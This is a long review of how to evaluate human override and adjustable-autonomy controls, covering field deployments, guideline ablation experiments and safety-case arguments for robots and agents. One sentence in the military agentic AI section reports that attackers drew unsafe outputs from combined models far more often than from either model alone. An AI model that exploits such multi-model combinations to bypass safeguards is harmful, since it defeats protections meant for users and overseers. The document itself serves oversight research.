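The same tubes also led to the opposite request, for more automation. Microbial film kept narrowing them, and the staff cleared it by turning up the airflow. As the film matured, they had to do this more often, including at night and on weekends, and when they forgot, a tube clogged. Their engineer asked whether the planning software could take over. The builders wrote a scheduler that compared the pressure in each tube with its limit every hour, chose a tube and cleared it. By the end of the test, it was clearing one tube an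 hour, day and night, with occasional manual help. The staff could still set each tube's pressure limit. The need for automatic clearing appeared only after the film had been growing for months.

### A rover team whose problems changed

A need can also change as the machine becomes more capable. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, observed a team for two years as its scientists explored Chile's Atacama Desert using a distant rover. The obstacles to common ground, meaning an accurate shared understanding of the rover's surroundings, plans and actions, differed with the rover's level of autonomy. When the rover decided little for itself, people mostly lacked information about its surroundings, but when it decided more, they had trouble working out what it had done and why.

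Solving the first problem with more pictures would therefore not have solved the second. An evaluator who tests a control facility at one level of autonomy should be wary of assuming it will work as well after the next software upgrade. Autonomy may not explain the whole change, though, because over two years people also learn and the project develops.

### Builders on the duty roster

None of these projects compared the same work with and without the control facility. Electric Elves replaced one decision method with another, and NASA compared its crewed test with earlier tests. The fall from 112 console hours a week is so large that the automation almost certainly caused most of it, but it gives little evidence about the value of being able to override the automation. To measure that, NASA would have needed a second crew with the same software and no way to intervene, and nobody would seal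 people in a chamber under those conditions. Companies that run robotaxis or coding agents now have far longer records, but longer records do not by themselves show how the same work would have gone without the control facility.

The users were also unusual. Two of the agents that cancelled the wrong meetings belonged to researchers who had built the system, and the builders won four of the seven speaker auctions. At NASA, the control engineers took turns on the duty roster. People who know how a system works will probably find the right control faster than a stranger would, and they may be more forgiving of its faults. But when a system surprises its own designers, they clearly did not foresee the event. The objection is also weaker for the water laboratory, where people who had not written the software requested the purge control and the scheduler.

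A more serious difficulty is that the water test included the builders as part of what was tested. They could rewrite procedures while the system ran, and after the first month they discussed such changes with the water team every week. "Purge By Staff" did not exist when somebody first needed it. From the start, the staff did have a set of commands for single pumps and valves, which the programmers had made for testing their own code and then handed over. Such basic commands depend on very few assumptions about what will go wrong, so they are useful in an unforeseen situation. A crew on Mars could have the same commands but would have no programmer nearby. Although the water test is good evidence about operators whose programmers are close by, it is much weaker evidence about operators working alone.

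### Finding a need and measuring a benefit

Defenders of real use can answer that discovering a need does not require a comparison group. One well-documented occasion when staff had to purge the tubes, and purging set off the shutdown, is enough to show that operators need to suspend a shutdown. Showing that the facility is beneficial, however, requires comparing outcomes with and without it, and a record of use contains only outcomes with it.

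Sometimes the second outcome is hardly in doubt. Without the purge control, the low pressure would have triggered the shutdown, because the designers had written the code that way. The scheduler is a slightly harder case. Bonasso and colleagues believe that the microbes would not have lasted through the second half of the test without it. This is plausible because the staff were already falling behind, although a larger night shift might also have managed for a while.

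With the constraints in Electric Elves, the benefit is much less clear. Friday's planner chose the best strategy from a set, and a constraint only removes strategies from that set, so it can never improve the result by the planner's own estimates. A constraint therefore improves decisions only if the user knows something missing from the planner's model. Scerri and colleagues expected people's knowledge of their own habits to meet this condition, and it may well have. They measured the effect on planning. Ten constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28 percent, but neither figure shows whether meetings went better. People may also have valued the constraints for the reassurance alone.

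The reply does not cover needs that nobody notices, since nobody will ask for a control to meet them. A request also does not show how often the need will arise. NASA's engineers quickly asked for more remote interaction than the project could provide. Security rules kept the water team from trying remote commands, though Bonasso and colleagues recall several occasions when restarting a subsystem from home would have been convenient. Those occasions are a good reason to build a prototype, but they do not show that people would restart the right subsystem from a small screen late at night.

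The rover project shows how the two kinds of work can follow one another. In her thesis, *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, Stubbs points out that a rover lacks its users' specialised knowledge, so it cannot ensure that its response to an unexpected event fits their goals. The users may also get too little data back to understand the rover. She proposed a software proxy that stands in for the rover and comments on a plan before the rover carries it out. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) then found that people who used the proxy performed an exploration task better and more efficiently, and understood the rover's capabilities more accurately.

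Fieldwork had identified the need, but measuring the benefit took a study with a set task. This counts against the claim that *only* real use can show whether a facility works. The study does not settle how much the proxy would help when something unexpected happens in the desert, because the proxy gives feedback on a plan before anything has disrupted it.

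## The view that design guidelines should be tested by removing them

The robot proxy follows the general rule of commenting on a plan before carrying it out. Designers could apply the same rule to a delivery robot or a coding agent. Some evaluators would rather test such rules than finished systems, because they cannot test the systems in the unforeseen situations where people will need them.

They argue that a design guideline is supposed to give a system some property. An evaluator can measure that property today, without knowing what situations the system will face. If a machine shows what it will do next, its users should be able to predict its next action. If it lets them change a task midway, they should be able to do so quickly and without disrupting its other work, and it should carry on safely once they hand the task back.

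A finding about a guideline may also stay useful longer than a finding about a product. The results of the Birmingham experiments apply mainly to EMICS, and a new version could behave differently. If researchers established that people rescue more failing robots when they can see a robot's next action, the designer of a quite different robot could use the result.

### How to remove a guideline

An ablation of a guideline takes four steps:

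1. State the property that the guideline should produce and how to measure it.
2. Build one version of the system that follows the guideline and one that does not, and keep everything else the same.
3. Give both versions to comparable people with the same tasks.
4. Compare the measurements.

The evaluator should name the property before the test, because one comparison can produce a dozen results. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of an AI product on 13 measures of user experience. If a guideline had no effect and 13 measures were independent, the chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level would still be 49 percent, so an evaluator who picked the property afterwards would often find a difference.

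In the second step, a version that "does not follow the guideline" could be one designed without the guideline in mind or one designed to violate it. If the guideline is to make a machine easy to stop, the first might have an ordinary stop button that nobody gave much thought to, and the second might have one buried three menus deep. Burying the button will make the guideline look more valuable, but hardly any designer would do that, so the result exaggerates what the guideline adds to normal practice.

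Removing a guideline while keeping everything else the same is also hard. The robot framework described earlier had a separate override interface that researchers could take out, but a guideline may affect many parts of a system. Even a simple removal has side effects. Without the display of the next action, users have one less thing to look at and may notice something else instead.

### Redirecting a simulated pilot

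EASE, the system behind the simulated fighter pilots mentioned earlier, has several features that an evaluator could treat as guidelines. Scerri and Reed built each pilot out of many small programs, called agents, that each handle part of its behaviour. On a patrol, a mission agent runs the whole flight and contracts another agent to fly to each waypoint. One agent keeps the aircraft away from obstacles and another prevents extreme manoeuvres. The agents that steer the aircraft negotiate over its next action. A component called a factory suggests an action, the agents score how well it would suit them, and the factory uses the scores to choose.

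A user controls all this through a window nicknamed The Boss, which lists the active agents as a tree. The user can end, pause or create an agent during the run, and ending one also ends every agent working under it. The agent above the ended one then reacts as it would to any other success or failure, so marking a waypoint as done sends the aircraft to the next one.

Reed (2005), in *A User Controlled Approach to Adjustable Autonomy*, concludes that being able to modify agents during a run made the system better and more flexible. The flexibility follows almost from the definition of adjustable autonomy, but whether the system is better depends on the comparison, which an ablation would supply. Scerri and Reed do mention that creating agents was particularly useful in early evaluations, but this was for testing the simulated pilots, a developer's job that may be quite unlike rescuing a mission.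 Firmer evidence matters because, according to the Dissertations.se abstract of Scerri's doctoral thesis, *Designing agents for systems with adjustable autonomy* (2001), people are deploying multi-agent systems in more complex domains and giving them more responsibility for critical tasks.

An evaluator could remove three of the features like this:

| Guideline | Version without it | What to measure |
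|---|---|---|
| Let users see why the machine is acting | The tree of agents, without their calculations | How often users can tell a mistake from a sensible choice |
| Let users change one task and leave the rest alone | A single switch to full manual control | How long a change takes and how many other tasks it disturbs |
| Treat a user's change like any other success or failure | Users end a task and then restart the mission by hand | How often the mission carries on correctly |

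Scerri and Reed want users to look at an agent's calculations because a strange action may be an error, or the agent may have correctly considered something that the user overlooked. The tasks used to test this first guideline therefore have to include both cases. If every strange action were an error, a user could get a perfect score by always overruling the agent, without ever looking at a calculation.

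### A game that raised autonomy and left out coordination

*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, offers the broader guideline that designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other, and let this shape what the machine does on its own. This dependence requires matching abilities on both sides. If a person needs to know a robot's status, the robot must be able to report it, and if a person can help a robot navigate, its navigation software must be able to accept the help.

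To show what happens when designers neglect this, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in. Twenty-four students played once at each of four levels of autonomy:

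- At level 1, the person ordered every single action, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.
- At level 2, one command covered several actions, but the person still made every decision.
- At level 3, the person told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
- At level 4, the person told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did the rest.

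The agent never made a mistake, and at every level of autonomy it reported only that it had finished what it was told to do. Johnson and colleagues predicted that more autonomy would make the agent less work to manage but harder to follow, so teams would not do best at the highest level.

The players' rankings supported both parts of the prediction about the agent. Working with it became less demanding at each higher level, and they became less aware of what it was doing and would do next. At level 4, the agent blocked its partner from entering a room far more often than at any other level. Fifteen of the 24 players thought their team did best at level 3, and only four chose level 4. Players also preferred level 3, and one reason they gave was that it was "automatic, but still have control".

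The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion times improved and then worsened as autonomy rose, but the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.20). Times varied by around 160 seconds from run to run, while a mistake such as fetching the same colour twice added perhaps 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 4 was not the fastest for 20 of the 24 players (83 percent). One would expect 18 even if the level made no difference, because each level would then be the fastest for a quarter of the players. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five at level 4 and three at level 1, which is too few to show much.

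This experiment is only half of an ablation because all four levels of autonomy lacked support for coordination. The results therefore can't show whether support would have prevented the problems that appeared as autonomy rose. Testing that would require running each of the four levels with and without support, eight conditions in all. If support matters the way Johnson and colleagues think, it should help little at level 1, where the player already makes every decision, and a lot at level 4.

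Players also had less control at level 4. The researchers gave players only the highest-level commands available at each level, so that nobody would steer a capable agent step by step. A player at level 4 who wanted the agent to fetch the red block next had no command for it. Players may therefore have disliked level 4 partly because they lost control, and not only because the agent was opaque. Letting players switch from level 4 to level 3 at any time would separate these two causes. It would also test *adjustable* autonomy, which none of the four levels offered.

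In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a second experiment that gives some clues about what the support should consist of. Twelve people played the game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. They could have completed the task without telling each other where they had seen a colour or when they had picked up a block, but such messages typically made up about 60 percent of what they said. As the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress updates came to dominate.

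The second experiment does not show that it helps for an agent to announce when it picks up a block, because people also say a great deal that makes no difference. A designer could reasonably conclude that the agent should make this announcement, and an evaluator could test this by adding it to the level 4 agent and measuring how long both players hold blocks of the same colour. In 2012, this waste occurred almost entirely at level 4, the only level at which the agent chose its own colours.

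### Eighteen guidelines for everyday products

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft, is the best-known set of guidelines for AI products. The team gathered 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut these to 20 guidelines. Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for places where existing products followed or broke the guidelines. The list after this step had 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 popular products.

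Three of the 18 guidelines are about overruling the machine. Users should be able to dismiss a service they do not want, correct the system when it is wrong, and set in general terms what it monitors and how it behaves. The practitioners found a shopping site whose suggestions were easy to scroll past, a voice assistant that let people edit a reminder, and a photo organiser with a setting for location history. The team's evaluators at first confused corrections with settings, so the team added "global" to the guideline on settings. The difference also matters for adjustable autonomy. A pilot who skips one waypoint is correcting the system, while one who tells the aircraft never to fly below a certain height is changing a setting.

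The practitioners judged whether the guidelines were clear and relevant. Those judgments are useful, but a guideline that is clear and applies to every product may still not help users.

The cut from 20 guidelines to 18 is also a reason for caution. Amershi and colleagues originally had one guideline about telling users when they should take over, and another about handing the work to a person where that made sense. The evaluators found few applications of either, so the team folded both into a guideline about limiting a service when the system is uncertain of the user's goals. That is probably fine for a shopping site, but a machine in an unforeseen situation may be quite certain and wrong, and then a rule about uncertainty will not lead it to call for help. The lack of existing products that tell users when to take over is weak evidence against such a guideline, since most of the products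 the team inspected were things like email filters and photo organisers, where nobody urgently needs to take over.

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) went beyond the relevance of guidelines to test their effects. In a factorial survey, people respond to descriptions that the researchers vary systematically. Here the descriptions varied in whether a product applied or violated a guideline and whether its AI performed optimally, giving four combinations for each guideline. The study used a mixed design, so each participant saw both versions of one factor but only one version of the other.

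Varying the AI's performance is a good idea, particularly for the guidelines on correction and dismissal. Users have nothing to correct when the AI is always right, so a test with a faultless AI could make an excellent correction feature look worthless. General settings could still be useful with a faultless AI, because two people may want it to behave in different ways.

Li and colleagues propose the method for judging designs before anyone builds them, and it suits that purpose. It measures how users perceive a product, but people may like the thought of an override and never use it. In the office game, for example, players left most of the agent's questions unanswered. Similarly, players of Blocks World for Teams had a significant preference for level 3 but were not significantly faster at it. A survey is an inexpensive way to find guidelines that nobody wants, but somebody still has to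 implement the others and watch people use the result.

Averaging results across users may also hide a guideline's effect. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) broke down data from 1,016 people by five cognitive styles, including attitude to risk, in *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*. Cautious people might, for example, press an override too early and bold people too late. Making it easier to press might then help the bold and harm the cautious, and an ablation that reported only the average could show no effect.

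### Two guidelines that do the same job

Removing guidelines one at a time can give badly wrong answers if the guidelines affect each other. In an invented example, a warehouse robot sometimes heads for the wrong shelf, and the *recovery rate* is the share of these errors that the operator corrects within two minutes. One guideline is to show where the robot will go next. In the middle column of the table, the designers combine this guideline with a warning sound when the robot leaves its planned route. In the right-hand column, they combine it with a button that cancels a trip before it starts, which is the only way to stop a trip in that version.

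| Recovery rate (invented) | Display and warning | Display and cancel button |
|---|---|---|
| Both guidelines | 80% | 80% |
| Display only | 80% | 40% |
| Warning or button only | 80% | 40% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% |

Either the display or the warning is enough for operators to notice an error, so an evaluator who removes only one of them finds no change. If a designer concludes that both are useless and drops them, the recovery rate falls from 80% to 40%. The overlap is measured by taking the rate with both, subtracting the two rates with only one, and adding the rate with neither: 80 − 80 − 80 + 40 = −40 points. If the guidelines' effects simply added up, the result would be zero.

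The display and the cancel button help only when operators have both. With only the display, operators can see the error coming but cannot stop it, and with only the button, they do not know when to press it. Removing either one therefore lowers performance by 40 points. Someone who adds these losses together will credit the two guidelines with an 80-point improvement, although together they improve performance by only 40.

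To catch such effects, the evaluator has to remove guidelines in combination. With *k* guidelines, removing one at a time requires *k* + 1 versions, including the complete one, but testing every combination requires 2*ᵏ*, because each guideline can be present or absent.

| Guidelines | One at a time | One or two at a time | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
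| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 19 | 172 | 262,144 |

Testing every combination of Microsoft's 18 guidelines with 20 participants per version would require more than five million people. Removing guidelines in pairs is a sensible compromise and would expose the overlap in the invented example, but it misses cases where three guidelines have the same effect. Evaluators can also test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations if they assume that interactions among many guidelines are small.

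If a guideline amounts to a switch in the software, extra versions take little work to build, and most of the effort goes into testing them. Guidelines of the kind that Johnson and colleagues propose are harder to remove. In their view, the abilities needed for joint work interact with a machine's autonomy at a deep level, so designers have to include them from the beginning. A version without them is close to being a different machine, and a difference in results could come from any of the other things that changed.

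Showing that removing a guideline made no difference also takes a lot of data. With 20 independent errors per version and a recovery rate near 80 percent, the 95 percent margin on the difference between two versions is about 25 points either way. A fall of 40 points would probably stand out, but a fall of 15 could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 120 errors per version.

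Overlap also causes a problem specific to unforeseen situations. Suppose an unlisted event silences the warning. Operators who also have the display still correct 80 percent of errors, while the rate for those with only the warning falls to 40 percent. The display is a backup, but removing it in a test where the warning always works would make it appear to contribute nothing. An ablation under normal conditions therefore undervalues backups, which designers include largely because they do not know what will break. An evaluator can correct for this by repeating the ablation with other parts of the system switched off.

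### From a measured property to an unforeseen situation

Even a perfect ablation shows only that a guideline produces a property, and people want to know whether that property will help when something unforeseen happens. Load is worth measuring in a rope because so many uses of rope depend on it, but the uses of an override may not depend on any property that simple.

In Blocks World for Teams, the agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose from level 1 to level 4, but the teams did not finish significantly faster. An engineer could easily have chosen idle time as the property to improve, and an ablation would then have seemed to confirm that the design worked. Since this can happen in a simple game where the machine never makes a mistake, one should be very careful about inferring better team performance from an improved property in an emergency.

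*RT4T* usefully sorts measurements by when they are taken. Before a task, evaluators can measure how many different ways a team could do its work. During the task, they can observe whether the team recognises a problem and changes its approach. Afterwards, they can measure how well it performed over a range of situations. Most properties that guidelines are meant to produce fall into the first group. For example, EASE offers its users many ways to intervene, but counting them does not show whether users will think of the right one in time.

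The property may also fail in the situation that calls for it. The Boss lets a user create an agent only from a list of types, so it can't help someone who needs the aircraft to do something no agent was written for. Or the property may hold and do harm. A user who can end or pause any active agent can presumably pause the one that avoids obstacles, which might save the mission in one strange emergency and crash the aircraft in another. A test that measures only how fast users can pause an agent will favour the version that makes both outcomes easier to bring about.

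Defenders of guideline testing can reply that some properties are necessary in any situation. To rescue a machine through its control facility, a person must notice the trouble, find a suitable control and get the machine to obey. The recovery rate cannot be higher than the success rate for any one of these steps. If operators notice only 30 percent of obvious errors in a quiet laboratory, they will probably not rescue most missions in an unforeseen emergency, unless such emergencies are much easier to notice. This reasoning supports predictions from bad results more than from good ones, because operators who notice 95 percent of errors in the laboratory may still not know what to do about a new one.

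Evaluators can test a property without anticipating the situation if the property does not depend on why the user intervened. In EASE, the mission agent reacts to the end of a waypoint in the same way whether the aircraft reached it or the user saw smoke there and marked it as done. Suppose a system has 20 types of agent with five states each, and a user can interfere with an existing agent in three ways, by ending it as a success, ending it as a failure, or pausing it. That makes 300 cases, and a program could try them all and check that the rest of the mission carries on. Interfering with several agents at once would add many more cases, but they would still come from a finite list of commands rather than from everything that might go wrong in the world.

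This kind of test can show that the aircraft will accept a change and continue, but not that a user who sees smoke will think of skipping the waypoint, or that skipping it is wise. To test those, evaluators need to watch people respond to events, as in the studies of displays built for unforeseen plant events. They could give operators several versions of a system and problems that the designers did not choose, then record how much each version lets users see or change and how often the operators recover. If the versions that let users see or change more also led to more recoveries across quite different problems, there would be some reason to trust that property in a situation outside the test. If the recovery rate stayed the same, the designers would know that improving the property had not helped operators recover.

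## The view that evidence must be combined in a structured argument

Suppose a company follows all of this advice for its delivery robots, which have an override that lets a remote operator stop or steer them. The company runs an experiment with hidden faults, studies a year of logs, and tests its design guidelines by removing them. None of the three resulting reports shows that the override will help when a robot meets something nobody planned for. The experiment covers faults that somebody staged, the logs cover what happened that year, and the guideline test covers a property such as how quickly a robot stops.

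People who hold the fourth view would have the evaluators write down the whole claim about the override, say which evidence supports each part, and identify any part that has no support. This exposes gaps that can be missed in separate reports, and it makes it harder to claim more than a result supports. A company could not, for example, use the ablation of the override interface described earlier as evidence that people will approve the right requests.

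### How an assurance argument is built

Engineers have written structured safety arguments, often called safety cases, since the 1970s. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a stricter way of writing them. In outline:

1. State the main claim precisely enough that it is either true or false.
2. Break it into smaller claims that together imply it.
3. Add a side claim that the list of smaller claims is complete, and support that too.
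4. Tie each of the lowest claims to evidence, and explain why the evidence supports it.
5. Search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step. Answer each one, or record a decision to live with it.

People easily forget the side claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a test process is said to be sound if the testers can tell a pass from a failure, follow a sound procedure, and test the actual software, but this follows only if nothing else could spoil the tests. Anyone who cannot yet show this can add a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it unsupported as a constant reminder of the gap.

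Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, one measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)]

Here *P*(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that operators step in when they should, and the evidence is that the company had no serious accident last year. If that was 95 percent likely with alert operators and 90 percent likely with inattentive ones, the measure is only 0.03. Suppose the operators also corrected 18 of 20 hidden faults. If that was 60 percent likely if the claim is true and 5 percent likely if it is false, the measure is 0.85. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield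 and Rushby seldom want evaluators to put numbers on them. Asking whether the evidence would have been likely even if the claim were false is usually enough.

### The override on a delivery robot

An argument for the delivery robot's override might start from the claim that the override lets operators prevent harm the robot would otherwise cause, including in situations the designers did not foresee. The example is invented, but a real company could collect the kinds of evidence it uses.

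| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can reach the override | Connection logs from every route, and unannounced drills | Two robots may need help at once |
| They understand the situation | An experiment with hidden faults, in which operators explain what is wrong | The operators had trained that morning |
| The override takes effect in time | Measured delays, compared with the time available in recorded near misses | The mobile network may be slower during a big event |
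| Control returns safely to the robot | Automated tests of the handback from every software state, and logs of real handbacks | Someone may have moved the robot in the meantime |
| The override helps in events nobody listed | Problems that outsiders devised and withheld, and records of real surprises | The next surprise may resemble none of these |

Writing the argument often forces its author to narrow a claim. Suppose the robot travels at 6 kilometres an hour, and two seconds pass between a hazard appearing and the stop command arriving. The robot covers 3.3 metres in that time and another 0.4 metres while it brakes for half a second. The override can therefore prevent a collision only if the hazard appears at least four metres ahead. If a child steps out two metres away, the robot has to stop by itself.

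The claim about unlisted events differs from the other four, for which all the evidence comes from events that somebody staged or that have already happened. To apply that evidence to an unlisted event, the author has to assume that the event will leave the operator's connection, view and available time much as they were in the tests. By the argument from the written scenario, nobody can test this assumption on an unlisted event, so the claim rests on an inference no matter how much evidence accompanies it.

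The inference is more reasonable if operators have coped with withheld problems that differed greatly from one another. Evaluators of nuclear control rooms also rely on this kind of extrapolation. It is also more reasonable if operators can use basic commands, such as stopping and steering a robot or the pump and valve commands in NASA's water test. But stopping, though harmless on a pavement, could be disastrous on a tram track, so operators need to understand where the robot is to use even the simplest command.

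A rough calculation shows how much confidence in the main claim depends on the claim about unlisted events. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if the smaller claims are independent and together imply the main one, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidences in the smaller ones. If the company is 95 percent confident in each of the first four claims and 50 percent confident in the claim about unlisted events, the product is 41 percent. Further testing that raised the first four to 99 percent would raise the product only to 48 percent, and no amount of such testing could raise it above 50 percent.

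The claims probably aren't independent, since a lost connection takes away both the override and the camera picture. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim (four of 5 percent and one of 50 percent), which guarantees only 30 percent confidence. Neither figure is very reliable as a forecast. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results. The calculation is useful mainly for showing the company which claims are not worth testing next.

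### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Carmakers have to argue about unlisted events too. ISO (2022), the international standards body, wrote ISO 21448 for road vehicles that can be dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. An emergency braking system may, for instance, mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard. The standard covers remote operation where it could create a hazard, and it lists handing over authority among the measures that can improve safety. A pavement robot is not the kind of vehicle ISO had in mind, but the same division of scenarios works for it:

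| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The robot waits at a red light | Low sun hides a kerb from the camera |
| Unknown | An unlisted event that the robot handles well | An unlisted event in which the robot causes harm |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly, but rely on statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. A long test drive may also reveal a new hazard, which engineers can then work on as a known one. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the whole method as shrinking the group of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

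Reducing the number of unknown hazardous scenarios doesn't necessarily make a system much safer, because some scenarios pose more risk than others. If 99 out of 100 such scenarios each occur once a century and the other occurs every week, engineers who discover and fix 90 of the rare ones reduce the number of scenarios by 90 percent but prevent only about one of 53 events a year. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are.

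Statistical testing of the accident rate also cannot show how often an override prevents accidents. If robots meet an unlisted hazard on one trip in 10,000 and operators rescue half of them, the company will see one accident in 20,000 trips. It would see the same rate if such hazards were half as common and the operators never rescued any robots. The intervention log has the same ambiguity. More trips would measure the accident rate more precisely but would not distinguish between the two cases.

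*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also requires an automated vehicle to respond in an acceptably safe way when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of the conditions it was designed for. This requirement suits an override better. An evaluator can test the response by pushing the robot out of those conditions in many different ways, without claiming to have found every way the robot could leave them.

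### Indicators that can overturn a claim

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to keep monitoring vehicles in the field after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this includes checking whether their original estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles from the American safety organisation UL (2023), ties such monitoring to individual claims in the safety argument. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard prescribes topics for the argument but sets no pass or fail criteria, so each company has to justify its own.

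A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, used to test a claim against performance in the field. For example, the robot company might test its claim that the override takes effect in time by requiring that 99 percent of robots stop within a second of receiving the command. If the monthly figure falls to 97 percent, the claim is false, and the company has to fix the robots or revise the argument.

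*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) distinguishes lagging indicators (such as the number of collisions), which record harm that has already happened, from leading indicators (such as the number of unexpected emergency stops), which warn of harm before it happens. Under UL 4600, a company may not rely on lagging indicators alone.

Leading indicators are especially important for a feature that people seldom use. If operators override a robot three times in a month and the override works 90 percent of the time, there is a 73 percent chance that all three attempts succeed and reveal no problem. Regular unannounced drills would supply more data, though operators who get used to drills may respond better to them than to a real emergency.

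The company could even use an indicator for unlisted events, by counting the incidents that match no hazard on its list. If it expected one a quarter and recorded six, it would have to give up the claim that its list was nearly complete. A low count is less informative, because staff may file strange incidents under familiar headings.

Good results are also harder to use than bad ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that in an argument without numbers, an indicator can refute a claim or leave it unchanged, but cannot strengthen it. A year without violations should strengthen the claim somewhat, and calculating bounds on failure rates helps determine how much. The robot company would be borrowing a technique from UL 4600 and could not claim that the standard covers its override, because the standard is written for vehicles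 that normally drive without human supervision.

### Approvals with an owner and an expiry condition

A company that monitors indicators can still be relying on old tests of a system that has since changed. This problem is acute for AI agents that remember earlier work and choose their own tools. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which such agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what testing could support a promise of that sort. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, interviewed a dozen experts, and worked out what the methods take for granted. They found eight assumptions:

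- Testers can sort the system's possible behaviour into classes and let a sample stand for each class.
- They can specify its inputs when they design the test.
- The tools and platforms it connects to are settled before deployment.
- Repeated trials under the same conditions are independent draws from a stable process.
- Test results stay valid until somebody formally changes the system.
- The system's objective stays fixed.
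- The behaviour of the parts is a reliable guide to the behaviour of the whole.
- A human operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene.

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions. In one of their scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes observations with the agent's own inferences, and those inferences affect what the agent does later. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test. Against the assumption about parts and wholes, they cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models. Each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

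The assumption about the human operator resembles the first three claims in the delivery robot's argument. In another scenario, an officer approves an agent's repeated proposals to reassign military units. Approval rates rise both as the agent becomes more reliable and as approving becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure how often officers reject proposals and record why.

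Their remedy begins with narrower claims, such as claims about one role in a stated context. Evaluators then keep gathering evidence while the system is in service. They could run the same task many times before deployment to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies, and investigate when it later moves outside that range. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it a sample of the inputs that the live system receives, and measure how far the live system's behaviour has drifted from the copy's. A large enough change in behaviour would reopen the approval, even if nobody had changed the software.

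Richard and colleagues propose that a named owner take responsibility for the uncertainty that remains, under an approval with defined expiry conditions. For the delivery robot, approval might lapse when the company changes the video link, when each operator starts watching ten robots instead of five, or after six months in any case. The first two conditions work only because somebody foresaw that these changes would matter, whereas the time limit works even if nobody knows what has changed. An owner is most useful for the claim about unlisted events, where the evidence is weakest and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead anyway.

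Richard and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They inferred the strain on testing methods from the properties of agents rather than measuring it in operational tests. The documents they used are public and mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, so classified programmes may already have filled some gaps. Many of the techniques they suggest come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. It is also unsettled how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new approval.

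For adjustable autonomy, the paper's most important limit is that it does not assess methods for showing that a human can supervise the system. That would take studies with human operators, which the paper leaves out of its review, and it describes this omission as the largest gap. The paper is therefore more useful for keeping an approval up to date than for showing that an override deserved approval in the first place.

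### The danger of arguing for what one already believes

The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of such arguments. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe, and she objects to setting out to show this. In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she explains that people look for evidence that confirms their goal, so those trying to show that a system is safe will find supporting evidence whether it is safe or not.

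Leveson's example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The Nimrod example shows that a worthless argument can pass for a good one, although it doesn't show that careful arguments are worthless too. Leveson adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms of safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

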